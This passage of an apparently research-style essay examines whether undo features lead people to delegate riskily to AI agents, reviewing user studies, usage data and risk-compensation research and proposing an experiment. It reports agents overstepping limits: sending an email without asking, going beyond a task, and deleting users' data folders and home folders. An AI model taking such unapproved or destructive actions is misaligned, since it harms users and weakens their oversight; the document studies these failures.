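The break-even value of $r$ is 90%. If rewind actually recovered 95% of the damage, the owner would be right not to check, even though more errors would get through. So people who delegate more after getting an undo feature are not necessarily making a mistake.

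Overestimating undo doesn't always change the decision either. An owner who overestimated $r$ at 60% would still check, and one who believed it was 99% when it was actually 92% would be right not to check. A false belief changes the decision only when it puts the owner on the wrong side of 90%. An underestimate can do this too. If $r$ were 95% and the owner believed it was 50%, they would spend \$20 on checking to avoid an expected loss of \$10.

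$r$ also depends on whether the owner notices the error in time. If a feature could reverse 95% of the damage but the owner noticed only half of all errors before the copies expired, $r$ would be 47.5%. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy". They would also require, among other things, a tested recovery path and protection for work that people do after the agent's change.

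Few people do this calculation before they approve a command, but if they weigh risks even roughly this way, they should check more when an action is hard to reverse or a mistake would do serious harm.

### Whether people are more careful with irreversible actions

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. After each one they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales:

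| Task | Stakes, as the researchers framed them | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in some files | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

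The students trusted the agent least with the email, and wanted it to ask first far more than in any other task. All 20 remarked that it had sent the message without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for review.

High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. The researchers had also labeled the submission check irreversible, yet it had the lowest score for wanting the agent to ask. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything.

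The email task differed from the others in too many ways for the study to isolate the effect of reversibility. It was the only task in which the agent contacted another person, it always came second, and this version of OpenClaw showed no preview. The students also thought the agent did worst on this task, which alone could have lowered their trust. The researchers call for a follow-up that varies reversibility and visibility separately.

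The students had no undo feature, and they gave their ratings after the agent had acted. The study therefore suggests at most that people want more control over actions they see as irreversible. A false belief in undo could make people careless only if this is true, but the study does not show that the belief does make them careless. Participants in the TaskVM study reported higher trust in the interface with a rollback preview, but that interface also differed from the chat interface in many other ways.

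An experiment that recorded behavior found less sign of caution. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates do 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Twenty-three students had only the ordinary menus and forms. The other 50 also had an AI assistant, and the researchers told half of them to rely on it as much as possible.

Dizon and colleagues found that participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, the same as for tasks that only involved reading. The researchers had expected people to use it less for riskier operations. The averages were 0.35 for creating a record and 0.25 for updating one, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Roughly half of the variation in assistant use came from differences between people.

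Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because message counts don't show whether a request was careful. Only three of the tasks were deletions, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Participants probably had little to lose, since the researchers had built the application for the study. A deletion was presumably just as permanent whether participants clicked the button themselves or asked the assistant to do it, so a worried participant had a reason to be careful but not necessarily to avoid the assistant.

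### How past failures affect delegation

Users who have recovered from an agent's mistakes might come to think that mistakes do little harm. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It used 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 to sort users' complaints about agents into 23 kinds of failure. In 4.2% of the failures it found, an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking.

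The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five kinds of failure on five-point scales, which gave 365 ratings. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated their willingness to keep delegating 0.87 points higher.

One participant described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant used `git checkout` to discard all the agent's changes and redid the work themselves. They rated the failure slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

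This is consistent with the idea that easy recovery encourages delegation, but the study did not compare people who had recovered their work with people who had not. People who suffered a disastrous failure may also have stopped using agents, which would have excluded them from a sample of frequent users. The participant who used Git became more careful afterwards and began to state the limits of each task explicitly and review changes before committing them.

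The kinds of failure that people judged most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Undo does little for failures that nobody notices, even if it could reverse them.

### Autonomy in everyday use

Usage data could show whether people who have an undo feature check less. The most relevant published figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

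Anthropic did not compare users who rely on checkpoints with those who do not. Its figures on experience also don't allow a comparison from before and after checkpoints arrived, because they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Checkpoints arrived later that month, so these users had them almost from the start.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase can't confidently be attributed to checkpoints, because a new default model arrived at the same time and the number of users was growing fast. Anthropic could learn more by checking whether people turn off automatic approval after a rewind fails to restore a file. Some of them would be correcting a false belief about what rewinding can restore, though others might just be reacting to the loss.

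Users may also get few chances to discover the limits of undo. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's API, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. A programmer could therefore go for months without seeing a rewind fail to reverse something, though nobody seems to have tested whether this leads people to overestimate what undo can do.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents and how closely they checked the agents' actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in an activity, such as planning or testing, tended to approve the agents' actions without close review more often. This held for 48 of the 77 pairs of an activity and a type of action.

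None of the 110 comparisons between developers' use of a safeguard and the autonomy they granted was statistically significant. If safeguards made people bolder, developers who used them should have granted more autonomy. But the most common safeguards were approval prompts or warnings, restricted access and extra human review. These prevent mistakes instead of reversing them, so the result provides little evidence about undo.

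Some of the developers' answers also fit poorly with the model. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did. Under the model, they should have checked the most, because they had the most to lose. If people give so little weight to the size of a possible loss, a mistaken belief about how much of it they can recover may not change their behavior much.

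However, Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Undo would presumably matter to some of these developers, but the figure combines three different wishes and is based on what people say they would do.

Many users probably check less because checking is tedious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people who keep getting prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent is working. They note that one coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and that choosing "always allow" permanently widens what the agent may do.

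Fatigue increases $G$ in the model. If checking the price update cost the owner \$150 in time and annoyance, the owner could reasonably skip the check even with the correct $r$ of 30%, because the expected loss is only \$140. So a user who lets an agent run unchecked does not necessarily overestimate undo. The Cursor user lost the contents of a data folder when a test emptied it, and the Gemini CLI user lost home folders when the agent deleted them. Both had turned off a check, but neither was reported to have done so because they trusted undo.

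### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is present, which offsets some or all of the safeguard's benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that new US car safety standards had not reduced deaths overall because drivers responded by driving less carefully. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says that later work proved his results wrong.

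Research on helmets has also produced conflicting results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, summarizes several earlier experiments and surveys. In one, helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed. In another, men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. In a third, motorcyclists tended to compensate for wearing a helmet by speeding.

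A related claim is that drivers pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analyzed the data behind that claim and found no such association. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, which reviews studies that pool earlier results, found no clear causal link between helmets and riskier riding. It adds that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any such effect. If undo resembles helmets, a feature that works as users expect would probably do more good than harm, even if it makes them somewhat bolder.

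Those studies concern safeguards that do protect people, whereas someone who overestimates undo takes risks where they have no protection. The closest parallel is an experiment in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), which measured risk taking in the laboratory while participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks, although a helmet could not make the tests any safer.

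Participants in Gamble and Walker's study took more risks while wearing a helmet, even though they had been told it was only a mount for the eye tracker and had no reason to think it was protecting them. By analogy, a rewind button might make people bolder about emails, which it cannot recall. If so, undo could encourage risky delegation even among users who knew exactly what it covered, and correcting their beliefs would not help.

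Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply risk compensation to agents. They discuss systems that let an agent act only if they estimate that the action matches what the user wants closely enough. With a strict threshold, the agent asks the user more questions. If the system can easily undo mistakes, developers may be tempted to relax the threshold, and the agent will guess and fail more often. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard because developers get a smoother product while someone else bears the consequences of the failures. They propose that each rollback permanently lower the agent's reputation score, much as aviation safety programs record near misses.

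Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that they have not measured the effect in agents, and that researchers still debate it in the field where it originated. Their argument is mainly about developers and does not depend on anyone overestimating undo. A false belief could make the problem worse, though, if a developer relaxed the threshold for actions that the system cannot reverse. Even Bhatia and Neuman say that a database write "rolls back cleanly", which is generally true only until the database commits it.

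### An experiment to isolate the belief

To find out whether overestimating undo causes riskier delegation, researchers would have to change what people believe about a feature without changing the feature. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, did something similar by leading participants to believe that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles when nobody was getting help. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, this belief raised participants' expectations of their own performance, and the effect persisted after the puzzles. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) cites a paper by Villa and colleagues whose title reports that anticipating cognitive augmentation increases risk taking.

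For undo, researchers could give everyone the same coding agent and randomly assign them to three groups:

- The "exact" group has a rewind button that restores files changed with edit tools, and reads a description of exactly what it does and does not restore.
- The "vague" group has the same button, but reads only "Rewind to any earlier point".
- The "no rewind" group has no such button.

Participants would choose which of the agent's actions to approve automatically, and part of their pay would depend on the state of the project at the end. Some actions would be edits that rewind can reverse, but the agent would also take actions that rewind can't reverse, such as database changes and deletions by shell command.

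| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The exact group approves more edits automatically than the no-rewind group | People sensibly rely on a real safeguard |
| The exact group also approves more deletions and database changes than the no-rewind group | Having an undo button makes people bolder even when they know its limits |
| The vague group approves more deletions and database changes than the exact group, but about as many edits | Overestimating undo leads to riskier delegation |

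Participants should make these choices before trying the undo button, since a failed rewind would correct their belief. The researchers would ask afterwards what each person had thought the button could restore, because asking beforehand could change what people believe. If the vague group had approved more deletions but answered as accurately as the exact group, the difference in approvals would need an explanation other than overestimating undo.

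Recruiting enough people seems feasible. On his blog, the programmer Willison mentions a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers who did not know which behavior it was testing. With that many people split evenly into three groups, the experiment would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of the exact group and 50% of the vague group approved deletions automatically.
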